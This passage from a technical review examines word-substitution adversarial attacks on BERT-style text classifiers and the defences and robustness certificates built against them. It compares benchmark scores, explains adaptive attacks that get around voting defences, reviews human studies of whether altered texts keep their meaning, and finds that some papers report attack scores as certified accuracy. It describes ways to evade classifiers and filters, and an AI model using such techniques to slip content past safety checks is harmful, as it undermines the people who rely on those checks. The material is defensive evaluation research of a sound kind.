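| Data augmentation | Added adversarial sentences | 38.6% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| MixADA | Added sentences and blends of examples | 37.5% | 39.1% | 19.0% | 7.6% |
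| PGD | Shifted vectors | 24.8% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | Shifted vectors | 31.6% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| TA-VAT | Shifted vectors | 31.0% | 45.0% | 28.2% | 19.2% |
| InfoBERT | Shifted vectors | 31.8% | 42.4% | 19.2% | 11.3% |
| FreeLB++ | Shifted vectors, no maximum distance | 51.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 39.9% |
| DNE | Blends of synonyms | 28.7% | 42.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | Blends of synonyms | 28.2% | 32.7% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
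| SAFER | Random synonym copies | 31.8% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | Masked copies | 37.9% | 49.5% | 22.0% | 36.0% |

FreeLB++ came first in three of the four columns, and its accuracy on unaltered texts was slightly higher than ordinary BERT's. But under BERT-Attack on AG News it came seventh, and RanMASK came first. Data augmentation was second under TextFooler on AG News but shared last place among the defences on IMDB. Its training sentences can also only be generated if the attack is known in advance.

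SAFER's 39.5% on IMDB does not contradict the certified accuracy of 87.35% that Ye and colleagues reported for it with BERT, because the two tests used different substitution sets and classifiers. Li, Xu and colleagues gave the attackers counter-fitted synonyms and the defenders synonyms from ordinary GloVe vectors, and they averaged the network's outputs over 16 copies instead of taking a vote over 5,000. The certificate does not cover either change. For a company whose attackers choose their own synonyms, though, 39.5% may be more informative.

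### How the ranking shifts

Li, Xu and colleagues varied the number of candidates and the share of changed words only for undefended BERT. More candidates reduced its accuracy on AG News, but adding candidates beyond 50 reduced it very little further. They tested the defences only at the chosen limits, so the benchmark does not show whether looser limits would change how the defences rank.

Li, Xu and colleagues also tested defenders that know the attacker's synonyms. Under TextFooler on AG News, this knowledge raised SAFER's accuracy from 31.8% to 46.6%, DNE's from 28.7% to 44.9% and ASCC's from 28.2% to 39.0%. FreeLB++ would still rank first, but these three defences would move from the middle or near the bottom to second, third and fourth. Li, Xu and colleagues recommend testing without this knowledge because defenders can't control which synonyms an attacker uses. *Fast Adversarial Training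 against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also assumes that the defender doesn't know the attacker's synonyms. Its method shifts word vectors with a single gradient step, starting from information saved earlier in training, so each round takes less computation than the many steps of PGD.

Tuning mattered as much as synonyms. PGD was last among the defences under TextFooler on AG News, but its accuracy rose to 45.2% when Li, Xu and colleagues removed its maximum distance, which would have put it second. They ran the older methods with the original papers' settings but developed improved settings for their own variant, FreeLB++, so part of its lead over PGD comes from tuning.

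### Attacks that take the defence into account

The largest change in scores came from changing how SAFER and RanMASK combine the network's outputs for their copies of each text. The main ranking uses the average of these outputs. Replacing the average with a vote among the predicted labels sharply raised accuracy under TextFooler on AG News.

| Defence | Averaged outputs | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
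| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words masked | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words masked | 37.9% | 47.9% |

RanMASK with 5% masking was only 2.4 points better than undefended BERT when it used averaging, but the same network would have beaten every defence in the main ranking if it had used voting.

TextFooler relies on small changes in the score. Suppose all 100 copies of the review about tired jokes vote "negative", each with a probability of about 0.90. Replacing "tired" with "worn" lowers the probability to 0.80, but all 100 copies still vote "negative". An attacker who sees only the vote shares gets a score of 100% before and after. The same happens with every other single replacement, so a greedy attack finds none that helps. With averaged outputs, the attacker would see the drop and continue from there.

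The vote thus hides the information a score-based attack needs, even though the predictions on the copies have become less certain. An adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, can get around this. An attacker with white-box access can make random copies of the sentence, average the network's probabilities over them to guide the search, and submit the result to the vote. An attacker who sees only labels can start from a wrongly classified text and work back towards the original. A sentence that changes the averaged prediction may not change the vote, so voting may add some real robustness. TextFooler's 78.6% remains a valid upper bound on SAFER's robust accuracy for the substitutions TextFooler may use, but the bound may be very loose. Li, Xu and colleagues recommend averaging when comparing defences, because researchers had not yet developed effective attacks on votes.

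Testing SEM would require a different adaptive attack. Someone who knows the codes can ignore every substitute that shares the original word's code, since it cannot change the output. If only six words in a long review have substitutes with other codes, and each has two such substitutes, the classifier can receive only 3⁶ = 729 different inputs. The attacker could test them all in fewer queries than an ordinary attack often uses on a review.

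*Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) cites earlier work by Carlini and Wagner in which many apparent defences failed against adaptive or more carefully tuned attacks. For their own experiment, Hummel and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to recognise spam text messages with 98.75% accuracy. They then applied a fixed list of edits to a few spam messages, such as writing "netw0rk" for "network", adding spaces and appending a polite phrase. None of the edited messages passed as legitimate. But the edits were chosen without consulting the model, so the result doesn't show whether it would withstand a search that uses its scores to find edits that work.

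These experiments all used convolutional networks, recurrent networks or relatives of BERT. Their scores do not indicate how robust a classifier built from a large language model would be. That classifier would need its own tests, with the substitution sets, query limit and attacker's access to the model stated.

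## Whether adversarial sentences keep their meaning

An attack score counts every change of label as a classifier error, which is right only if the original label still fits the altered text. If a replacement turns a favourable review into a hostile one, a classifier that changes its label is correct. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) points out that an adversarial example defeats its purpose when the correct answer changes too. Training a classifier to ignore such a change makes it worse at its task.

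### A favourable review that turns hostile

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a TextFooler attack on a film review that read "Jagger, Stoppard and director Michael Apted deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride." TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling", "romantic" with "sappy" and "ride" with "motorbike", which changed BERT's label from positive to negative. All three substitutes met TextFooler's limits. "Motorbike" makes no sense here, but most readers would also label the altered review negative, because it calls the film baffling and sappy.

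This counts as a successful attack, and as an error by BERT when accuracy under attack is calculated. If a defender adds the sentence to the training data, it is labeled "positive", so the network learns that "baffling" and "sappy" should not change its prediction.

Suppose a certificate's substitution sets contain the same words. A classifier that gives the baffling version the label people would can never be certified on this review, whereas one whose output depends little on these adjectives can. The proof then guarantees that the certified classifier mislabels the baffling version.

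Suppose 10 of 100 test reviews have a version in their perturbation sets that a reader would label differently from the original. A classifier that labels every version as a reader would has a robust accuracy of 90%. If another classifier has a certified accuracy of 95%, at least five of its certificates are for those ten reviews, and each of the five guarantees that the classifier mislabels some version. Certified accuracy is still no higher than robust accuracy, and robust accuracy no higher than accuracy under attack, because all three compare the classifier's answer with the original label. But a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier agrees with readers more often.

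Attacks also tend to choose substitutes that change the sentiment, because these are often the words that most lower a good classifier's probability for the original label. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reviews have a version with a different true label, and the attack finds all of them. If it also finds real errors on 400 other reviews, its success rate is 50% and four fifths of its successes are valid. If a better classifier makes real errors on only 50 other reviews, the success rate is 15% and only a third of the successes are valid. The number of real errors has fallen to an eighth of its earlier value, but the success rate has fallen only to three tenths. Multiplying every success rate by the same validity rate would not correct this.

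### Stricter limits and fewer successes

Morris and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten people judged each of 100 successful adversarial texts per attack and dataset. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). The wording of the question matters because people tend to call two long passages "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed.

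Morris and colleagues then looked for similarity limits that matched these judgements. Workers rated pairs of words, and their average answer reached "agree" at a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between counter-fitted vectors. The TextFooler program they tested accepted pairs with a similarity as low as 0.5. For whole sentences, they compared limits from 0.95 to 0.99 in the same way and chose 0.98. They also added a grammar checker but did not change TextFooler's search. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT. MNLI, like SNLI, is a collection of sentence pairs for inference.

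| Dataset | Success, original limits | Success, stricter limits | Meaning kept, original limits | Meaning kept, stricter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| One-sentence film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | Not rated | Not rated |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | Not rated | Not rated |

The limit on word similarity accounts for most of the fall. Without it, the success rate on Yelp rises to 74.6%. Dropping only the limit on sentence similarity gives 22.9%, and dropping only the grammar check gives 5.8%. The search method has much less effect. On the one-sentence reviews, replacing TextFooler's greedy search with the genetic one raised success from 10.6% to 12.0% under the strict limits and from 91.1% to 95.0% under the loose ones.

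Some of the remaining successes are plain errors by BERT. It labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but changed the label to positive when "film" became "films".

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) gives another reason for TextFooler's high success rates. The program compared each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original, so small changes could add up to a large one. Comparing with the original reduced the success rate from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews of up to 80 words. Also raising the minimum similarity to 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences reduced it to 7.5% on AG News and 11.1% on Yelp.

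A strict limit also removes good substitutes, so the fall in these scores does not equal the share of attacks that were invalid. Hauser and colleagues criticise the limits of 0.9 and 0.98 used by Morris and colleagues for this reason, because workers in their own study accepted some replacements that scored lower. BERT may therefore be less robust to replacements that readers would accept than the strict tests suggest, though it is clearly more robust than the original scores suggested.

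### One replacement at a time

Hauser and colleagues also had people judge single replacements. For each of four attacks, they took 100 replacements, showed each one highlighted in a short stretch of text, and asked five workers whether the change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 5 meant "somewhat agree". The share of replacements that averaged above 5 was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. BAE did worst despite having the strictest limit on sentence similarity, which suggests that one badly chosen word barely changes a sentence vector.

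Most attacks change several words. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if people accept every replacement in it, and estimate the share of valid attacks as

Σ p(i) · vⁱ, summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …,

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words and v is the share of replacements that people accept. For TextFooler, v is 0.24, so an attack that changes one word is valid with a probability of 24%, one that changes two with 5.8%, and one that changes three with 1.4%. Weighted by how many words the attacks changed, this gives about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. Hence their conclusion that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

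The estimate assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. If good replacements cluster in the same texts, more attacks are valid than estimated. At the extreme, where a text's replacements are all good or all bad, roughly 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid. Hauser and colleagues instead expect fewer valid attacks than estimated, because readers who see several changes at once probably judge them more strictly.

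A poor replacement can also leave the original label correct. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". The two adjectives aren't synonyms here, but if the new phrase expresses any opinion, it is still praise. The 4% is therefore an estimate of how often an attack preserves the meaning of every word, and a much weaker guide to how often the original label is still right.

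### Which label readers give

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, used TextAttack to run nine attacks on classifiers for film and service reviews, and surveyed 378 people. Each person read five altered and five unaltered texts of at most 50 words, labelled each one positive or negative, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. The first column of the table repeats the single-replacement ratings for comparison.

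| Attack | Single replacements accepted | Texts given the original label | Texts judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Particle swarm | Not rated | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| Genetic, faster version | Not rated | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| All nine attacks | Not rated | 71.9% | 60.3% |
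| Unaltered texts | Not rated | 88.8% | 21.4% |

The first four attacks rank in the same order in both studies, although the levels differ widely. BAE's texts received their original label only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. TextFooler's texts received theirs almost as often as unaltered texts did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of TextFooler's successes on short reviews therefore seem to be real classifier errors, even though people accept few of its replacements as synonyms.

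Readers disagreed with the original label on 28.1% of all altered texts, but also on 11.2% of unaltered ones. If readers make mistakes equally often on both, about 22% of the altered texts must have switched to the opposite label. Some may instead have become too unclear to label. The particle swarm attack's 63.5% is below the roughly 70% that Zang and colleagues measured for their own program, possibly because TextAttack's version doesn't limit the share of words changed.

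The two studies that measured how visible the changes are reached similar results. In the survey by Morris and colleagues, judges said a computer had altered 57% of the reviews changed by TextFooler, compared with 18.6% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked people which words had changed. They identified 45% of the altered words in texts they suspected, and 52% when told how many words had changed.

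Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled texts evenly by the share of words changed, up to 40% for most attacks, so heavily altered texts are more common in their sample than in an attack's normal output. Readers found texts with more changes more suspicious, so the 60.3% suspicion rate is probably higher than it would be in practice. The number of changes did not affect whether readers gave the original label, which fits the observation that one well-placed word can reverse the meaning of a short review.

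### Checking validity on a large scale

Some benchmarks have people remove invalid texts before release. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) keeps an altered text only if at least four of five annotators agree on its label and that label matches the original. Filtering as a whole removed about 86% of the altered sentences from SST-2 and 87% of those from RTE, an entailment test. Annotation is the second stage of filtering, so these rates may include texts that failed an earlier check.

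*LBA* (2026), which introduces a label-only attack, uses GPT-4o to judge texts made to fool BERT with very few queries. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original film reviews correctly. On the film reviews, five attacks scored 60.6% to 66.2% for preserving meaning and 28.4% to 38.0% for fluency. On AG News, three of these attacks scored 75.5% to 82.1% for meaning but at most 13.7% for fluency. Attacks with a small query budget thus seem to damage short reviews about as much as the older attacks did.

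GPT-4o is also a classifier, so a substitution that fools BERT may fool it too. A low score can mean that the text's meaning changed or that GPT-4o made a mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges with human labels on a different task, deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. On texts produced by attacks, the judges' performance fell to near chance, and they greatly overestimated how often attacks succeeded. This may not hold for film reviews, but it is a reason to check a sample of any judge's verdicts against human ones.

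### Whether a change has to go unnoticed

Someone trying to get an abusive message past a filter does not care whether readers notice that he altered it. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that security research should start from such an attacker. They rank evading the filter and getting the message across, preferably after few queries, above small changes and good grammar.

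Their argument is a good answer to complaints about clumsy wording. When an attack tests a filter for spam, abuse or banned goods, an obviously altered text still counts as a success if readers can understand it, so the 60.3% of texts that looked suspicious do not undermine the argument. Morris and colleagues accept a similar case, in which people who download an illegal copy of a document know that someone has changed it and do not mind.

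The argument does not help when the substitutions remove the message. In one offensive sentence about a toaster, PWWS replaced "toaster" with "wassailer" and the swear word with "bally", so hardly anything offensive remained. A real attacker would more likely put a space inside the swear word and add a few friendly words at the end. This keeps the insult but is not a word substitution, so neither the attacks nor the certificates for substitution sets cover it.

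The argument also doesn't justify using altered texts in a benchmark that measures how well a model reads ordinary text, or in one that supplies training data. These uses involve no attacker, and a wrong label does harm regardless of intent. Chen, Gao and colleagues themselves say that small changes matter when the altered texts are used for training.

Some attackers need their changes to go unnoticed by people. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, give the examples of fake reviews and phishing emails, which must convince a reader after passing the filter. They had people rate the suspiciousness of texts from four attacks on a graded scale, because a missing letter that could be a typo and a string of odd synonyms are not equally suspicious. They then trained a model to predict the ratings, so that an attack can avoid suspicious wording.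 Human judgment is also an uncertain standard for suspiciousness. For one pair of sentences in the survey by Morris and colleagues, five of ten judges thought a person wrote the altered version, and five of ten thought the same of the original.

A benchmark meant to measure security has to specify an attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks for at least one realistic scenario for any set of rules studied in a security context. Most comparisons of word-substitution attacks use film reviews and let the attacker see the classifier's probabilities, and it is hard to find a real attacker in that situation. Success rates also vary widely with the task. When Chen, Gao and colleagues ran the particle-swarm attack on security datasets, it succeeded on 66.9% of hateful or offensive tweets but only 0.9% of emails in a spam test.

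### What certificates take over from their word lists

If even one substitute changes a sentence's true label, the certificate covers a sentence it should not. For a 20-word review with 80 substitutes in all, if each has a 1% chance of reversing the sentiment, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or 55%. Ye and colleagues use a minimum similarity of 0.8 for the substitution sets in SAFER. This is below the 0.9 at which judges in the study by Morris and colleagues agreed on average that a word pair keeps its meaning. Raising the minimum would shrink the sets, which cannot lower certified accuracy and may raise it, even if the classifier stays the same.

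When a substitution set is too large, the proof still covers every version that readers would accept. But training with that set teaches the classifier to give the same answer to texts that differ in meaning.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) measured this drawback in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. They trained BERT on MNLI using SAFER's method of randomly replacing words with synonyms, then attacked it with synonyms and antonyms. A synonym attack succeeded if the model's prediction changed. An antonym attack replaced a single word with its opposite and succeeded if the prediction stayed the same. For example, a classifier might still label two questions as duplicates after "difference" is changed to "sameness" in one of them.

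| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pairs | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| A2T, a form of adversarial training | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER's training gave the best protection against synonym attacks but the worst against antonym attacks. With RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. Accuracy on unaltered pairs hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

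The size of the effect may depend on the word list. Chen, Ji and Evans took synonyms from ordinary GloVe vectors, in which opposites can be close neighbours, so some of the "synonyms" in training may have been antonyms. Counter-fitted vectors might reduce the effect. All the figures in the last column are inflated because some antonym substitutions don't change the correct label. A2T reduced the success of synonym attacks without raising that of antonym attacks, so robustness to synonyms does not always increase vulnerability to antonyms.

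Balanced training pulls the network's internal vector for a text towards that of a version with synonyms substituted and pushes it away from that of a version with antonyms substituted. This cut the antonym attack's success rate to 34.3%, but the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as it did after SAFER's training, so a ranking based only on synonym attacks would put SAFER well ahead.

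## Growth-bound defences and attack scores reported as certificates

Another way to certify a classifier is to limit how fast its output can change. If a score changes by at most 2 for each unit of change in an input number, a substitution that shifts that number by 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.2. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, train networks to keep such limits low. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also limit how fast the rate of change itself can vary. The "certified robust accuracy" figures in the two papers, 84.3% and 90.7%, are accuracies under a particle-swarm attack. Neither paper reports how many sentences its limits can certify.

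### Limits on the rate of change

Write the word vectors of a sentence as one long list of numbers x, and let Fⁱ(x) be the network's i-th output. A growth bound matrix (GBM) M holds one limit for each pair of an output and an input number:

|∂Fⁱ/∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ for every allowed x.

The left-hand side is the rate at which output i changes with input number j. If substitutions add δⱼ to each number xⱼ and so turn x into x′, then

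Fⁱ(x) − Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| ≤ Fⁱ(x′) ≤ Fⁱ(x) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|.

A sentence is certified only if the correct label leads every other label by more than the sum for the correct label plus the sum for that label. With two labels and a single score, the score must exceed its own sum.

In the two-word example used for interval bounds, the classifier adds each word's first number, subtracts each word's second number and adds 0.2, so every entry of M is 1. The original sentence scores 0.8. Replacing word 1 changes its two numbers by at most 0.6 and 0.3, and replacing word 2 changes its numbers by 0.1 and 0.3. These changes sum to 1.3, which is more than 0.8, so the growth bound cannot certify the sentence. If the classifier added 0.8 instead of 0.2, the score would be 1.4 and the certificate would hold.

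The growth bound guarantees only that the original classifier's score stays above −0.5. Intervals gave a lower bound of −0.1, and the true minimum is 0.1. The growth bound is looser here because it uses only the size of each change, not its direction. Replacing word 2 raises the score by 0.4, but the bound counts this as a possible fall of 0.4.

During training, Bouri and Saoud minimise

(1 − β) · (loss on the text) + β · Σᵢ,ⱼ Mᵢⱼ,

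where β sets how much accuracy the training may give up for lower limits. On IMDB, this reduced the sum of the entries from 10,475 to 4,010 for a convolutional network (CNN) and from 96.5 to 45.3 for a bidirectional recurrent network (BiLSTM). Training is also fast. One epoch took 25 seconds for the BiLSTM, compared with almost five minutes for interval training.

Lower entries alone do not certify a sentence, because the score can shrink too. If training halved all four weights in the two-word example, the sum would fall from 1.3 to 0.65, but the score would fall from 0.8 to 0.5 and the sentence would remain uncertified. Certification still requires comparing the lead with the sum for each sentence.

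### Limits on curvature

The smooth growth bound tensor (S-GBT) T limits the second derivatives, which measure how fast the rates of change vary:

|∂²Fⁱ/∂xⱼ∂xₖ| ≤ Tᵢⱼₖ for every allowed x.

Bouri and colleagues then prove that

|Fⁱ(x′) − Fⁱ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼ,ₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|,

and they train on

(loss on the text) + β · Σᵢ,ⱼ Mᵢⱼ + γ · Σᵢ,ⱼ,ₖ Tᵢⱼₖ.

They describe the resulting certificates as tighter, but for any given network the new limit is the old one plus a term that is zero or positive, so it can never be tighter. Training with T may produce a network with a smaller M, but the older inequality would then give that network the better certificate too.

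Curvature can tighten a bound if the calculation uses the slope at the original sentence instead of the steepest slope anywhere. Suppose a score is 0.5 − x², where x lies between −1 and 1. The original input is x = 0.1, which scores 0.49, and a substitution can change x by 0.3. The slope is at most 2 in size, but only 0.2 at the original input. The curvature is 2 in size everywhere.

| Calculation | Largest possible fall | Certified? |
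|---|---|---|
| Steepest slope only | 2 × 0.3 = 0.60 | No |
| Steepest slope plus curvature, as published | 0.60 + ½ × 2 × 0.3² = 0.69 | No |
| Slope at the original input plus curvature | 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.09 = 0.15 | Yes |

The proof by Bouri and colleagues starts from the calculation in the last row but loses its advantage by replacing the slope at the original input with its limit M. Their CNN could not use the better version directly because its pooling step keeps only the largest response among all windows. When a different window becomes the largest, the slope can jump, and second derivatives do not capture that jump. The published inequality still holds for this network because M bounds the slope on both sides of the jump.

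The CNN has another peculiarity. In both papers, Mᵢⱼ is the largest weight, ignoring its sign, that filter i can apply to that entry of a word vector. The formula for the tensor multiplies two of these weights:

Tᵢⱼₖ = 0.77 · Mᵢⱼ · Mᵢₖ,

where 0.77 is the greatest curvature of tanh, the function the network applies after each filter. If S is the sum in the older inequality, the new limit is therefore S + 0.385 · S². For the CNN, then, penalising T means penalising the same weights again, with extra pressure on filters whose weights are already large. A gain from this training could come from the stronger penalty on weights, so it is not evidence that curvature matters. The tensor for the BiLSTM depends on the network's gates and cannot be reduced to M in this way.

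### Obstacles to certifying a whole review

The published limits apply to the numbers that the CNN or BiLSTM passes to the final layer, which computes the label scores. A certificate has to multiply these limits by the final layer's weights, which the training penalties do not include. This step is simple, but the limits are poorly suited to long texts.

In the CNN, each filter's output comes from a single window of three to five words, but the sum in the inequality covers every word in the review. If all 200 words of a review can change by similar amounts, this sum is at least 40 times the sum over a single five-word window, although the largest change in any one window would also be a valid limit. Interval bounds avoid this problem because they handle each window separately.

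For the BiLSTM, both papers compute the limits only for the last cell in each direction. Its inputs are one word and a summary of all the words before it. A change near the start of a review reaches this cell only through the summary, so a certificate would have to combine limits for all the earlier cells. If the limit grew by 5% per cell, it would grow about 39-billion-fold over 500 cells. Such a limit would be useless, because each LSTM output lies between −1 and 1 and so can't change by more than 2.

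### The 2026 experiment

Bouri and colleagues tested both networks on IMDB and on Yahoo! Answers, where the classifier sorts questions into ten topics. They attacked the networks with PWWS, the genetic attack and the particle swarm. They compared S-GBT with ordinary training and five defences: interval training, ATFL, SEM, ASCC and GBM. The table shows the published results for the two growth-bound methods.

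| Network and dataset | Training | Unaltered | PWWS | Genetic | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDB | GBM | 90.2% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% |
| CNN, IMDB | S-GBT | 79.4% | 80.3% | 83.0% | 92.3% |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | GBM | 89.6% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | S-GBT | 88.4% | 86.1% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| CNN, Yahoo | GBM | 72.8% | 66.2% | 66.1% | 67.3% |
| CNN, Yahoo | S-GBT | 63.3% | 88.6% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
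| BiLSTM, Yahoo | GBM | 73.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 68.6% |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo | S-GBT | 66.4% | 88.0% | 87.5% | 89.8% |

S-GBT has the highest published score under every attack, though its accuracy on unaltered text is 1 to 11 points lower than GBM's. Some of the figures are inconsistent. The paper reports gains over the best other defence of 5.7 and 15.8 points for the CNN under PWWS, but the gains calculated from its scores are 4.0 and 22.4. A separate search for the best β and γ on IMDB reached at most 82.0% for the BiLSTM under PWWS, less than the 86.1% in the main results.

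Bouri and colleagues argue that curvature should matter most against particle-swarm search. PWWS replaces words one at a time, whereas the swarm looks for replacements that reinforce each other, as a2 and b2 did in the earlier two-word table. Second derivatives measure this reinforcement. If a network's score had no curvature, the effects of replacements would add up, and a greedy search would do as well as a swarm.

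The argument is sound as mathematics, but the results give it little support. If reinforcing combinations were the GBM networks' main weakness, the swarm should have hurt them more than PWWS did, but it hurt them less in all four cases. On Yahoo, adding the tensor raised the scores by 20.5 to 23.4 points whichever attack was used. For the BiLSTM on IMDB, the largest gain was 9.3 points, under PWWS. Only the CNN on IMDB shows the expected pattern, gaining 8.0 points under the swarm and 4.0 under PWWS, and the CNN's tensor contains only products of the weight limits.

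The 2025 experiments also tested S4, a network that carries a summary from word to word using only linear updates. With GBM training, its accuracy on IMDB was 49.4% under PWWS and 42.6% under the swarm. The updates have no curvature, so something else must explain the swarm's greater success, possibly curvature in other parts of the network or the swarm's larger choice of substitutes.

### Where the "certified" figures come from

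The 2025 paper's introduction reports that GBM reaches 84.3% certified robust accuracy on IMDB, about 16.7 points more than interval training. But in the paper's results, 84.3% is the BiLSTM's accuracy under the particle swarm attack, exactly 16.7 points above the interval-trained BiLSTM's 67.6% under the same attack. The 2026 paper's introduction claims 90.7% on Yahoo, about 23.4 points more than GBM. That 90.7% is also a score under the swarm attack, this time for the CNN, and GBM's score there is 67.3%.

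These scores are therefore upper bounds on robust accuracy, and either network's certified accuracy could be as low as zero. Both growth-bound papers prove inequalities that could support certificates, but neither reports, in its main results or appendices, how many sentences have a lead that exceeds the sum.

The 2025 paper also makes the opposite substitution. It compares the 90.6% accuracy of BERT with GBM training under TextFooler with 84.4% for Text-CRS, which is a certified accuracy measured on 500 reviews that had already fooled an ordinary model. The 6.2-point gap is therefore between one method's attack score and another's certified accuracy. The same comparison lists SAFER at 9.5%, whereas the benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues reports 39.5%, so the lower figure is probably missing a digit.

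### Which sentences count

Ten of the twelve S-GBT scores under attack are higher than the same network's accuracy on unaltered text. Bouri and colleagues attack 1,000 sentences that the network first classifies correctly, so its initial mistakes don't lower the score under attack. If both percentages covered the same sentences, a higher score under attack would be nearly impossible, because an attack cannot correct a mistake the model has already made.

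Multiplying these scores by the accuracy on unaltered text converts them into shares of all sentences. For the CNN on IMDB, 92.3% of 79.4% is 73.3%. For the CNN on Yahoo, 90.7% of 63.3% is 57.4%. With 1,000 attacked sentences, chance could shift these estimates by one or two points.

The rows for ordinary training, interval training, ATFL, SEM and ASCC appear to count all sentences, including those misclassified before the attack. They are identical to the results in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022), which were measured on 1,000 randomly chosen test sentences. In that paper, the interval-trained CNN had 76.0% accuracy under the genetic attack on IMDB. This is close to the 75.0% that Jia and colleagues measured when they counted every review. They would have measured about 93% if they had counted only the reviews their network classified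 correctly before the attack.

Both growth-bound papers leave out Yang and colleagues' own method, Fast Triplet Metric Learning (FTML), which had the best score in nearly every comparison in the 2022 paper. FTML adjusts word vectors on much the same principle as the robustness-aware embedding described earlier.

The denominator for GBM is uncertain. Bouri and Saoud attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test sentences, which suggests that they counted them all, but they do not say how they handled sentences the model misclassified before the attack. They ran the attacks with OpenAttack and TextAttack. OpenAttack divides the number of successes by the number of sentences it receives, so the result depends on whether the user removes the misclassified ones first.

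The next table gives the particle-swarm results as percentages of all sentences so that they can be compared. The GBM column shows both possible readings.

| Network and dataset | S-GBT | GBM, if its score counts all sentences | GBM, if it counts only correct ones | Best of the four older defences | FTML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDB | 73.3% | 84.3% | 76.0% | 75.9% | 81.1% |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 81.7% | 84.3% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 78.8% |
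| CNN, Yahoo | 57.4% | 67.3% | 49.0% | 62.5% | 65.0% |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo | 59.6% | 68.6% | 50.1% | 61.9% | 67.8% |

S-GBT now leads the older defences only for the BiLSTM on IMDB. Over all three attacks, it beats FTML in one of twelve comparisons. Whether it beats GBM depends on which sentences the GBM scores are computed over. If they are computed over all sentences, S-GBT is worse in all twelve comparisons. If they are computed over only the sentences classified correctly before the attack, S-GBT is better in nine comparisons and worse in the three for the CNN on IMDB.

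Scoring only the sentences a classifier gets right before any attack also favours less accurate classifiers. The sentences they misclassify are left out of the score, and these are often borderline cases that would have been the easiest to attack. This effect could be large here, because the S-GBT CNN misclassifies about a fifth of unaltered IMDB reviews, roughly twice as many as the GBM version.

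### Which substitutes the attacks used

Both growth-bound papers define a word's allowed substitutes as its eight nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in the GloVe vectors. Their attacks take substitutes from other sources: WordNet for PWWS, counter-fitted vectors for the genetic attack and HowNet for the particle swarm attack. Even if the limits had certified some sentences, the 90.7% under the particle swarm attack would measure robustness to a different set of substitutes.

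The rows from Yang and colleagues differ in this respect too. Yang and colleagues define one synonym list for all their experiments, with up to eight counter-fitted neighbours per word, and apparently use it in every attack. This would explain why their interval-trained CNN scored almost the same on IMDB under all three attacks (75.9%, 76.0% and 75.9%). The GBM networks, by contrast, scored about eight points higher on IMDB under the swarm than under PWWS. The difference between the old and new rows therefore reflects the attack's word list and software as well as the defence.

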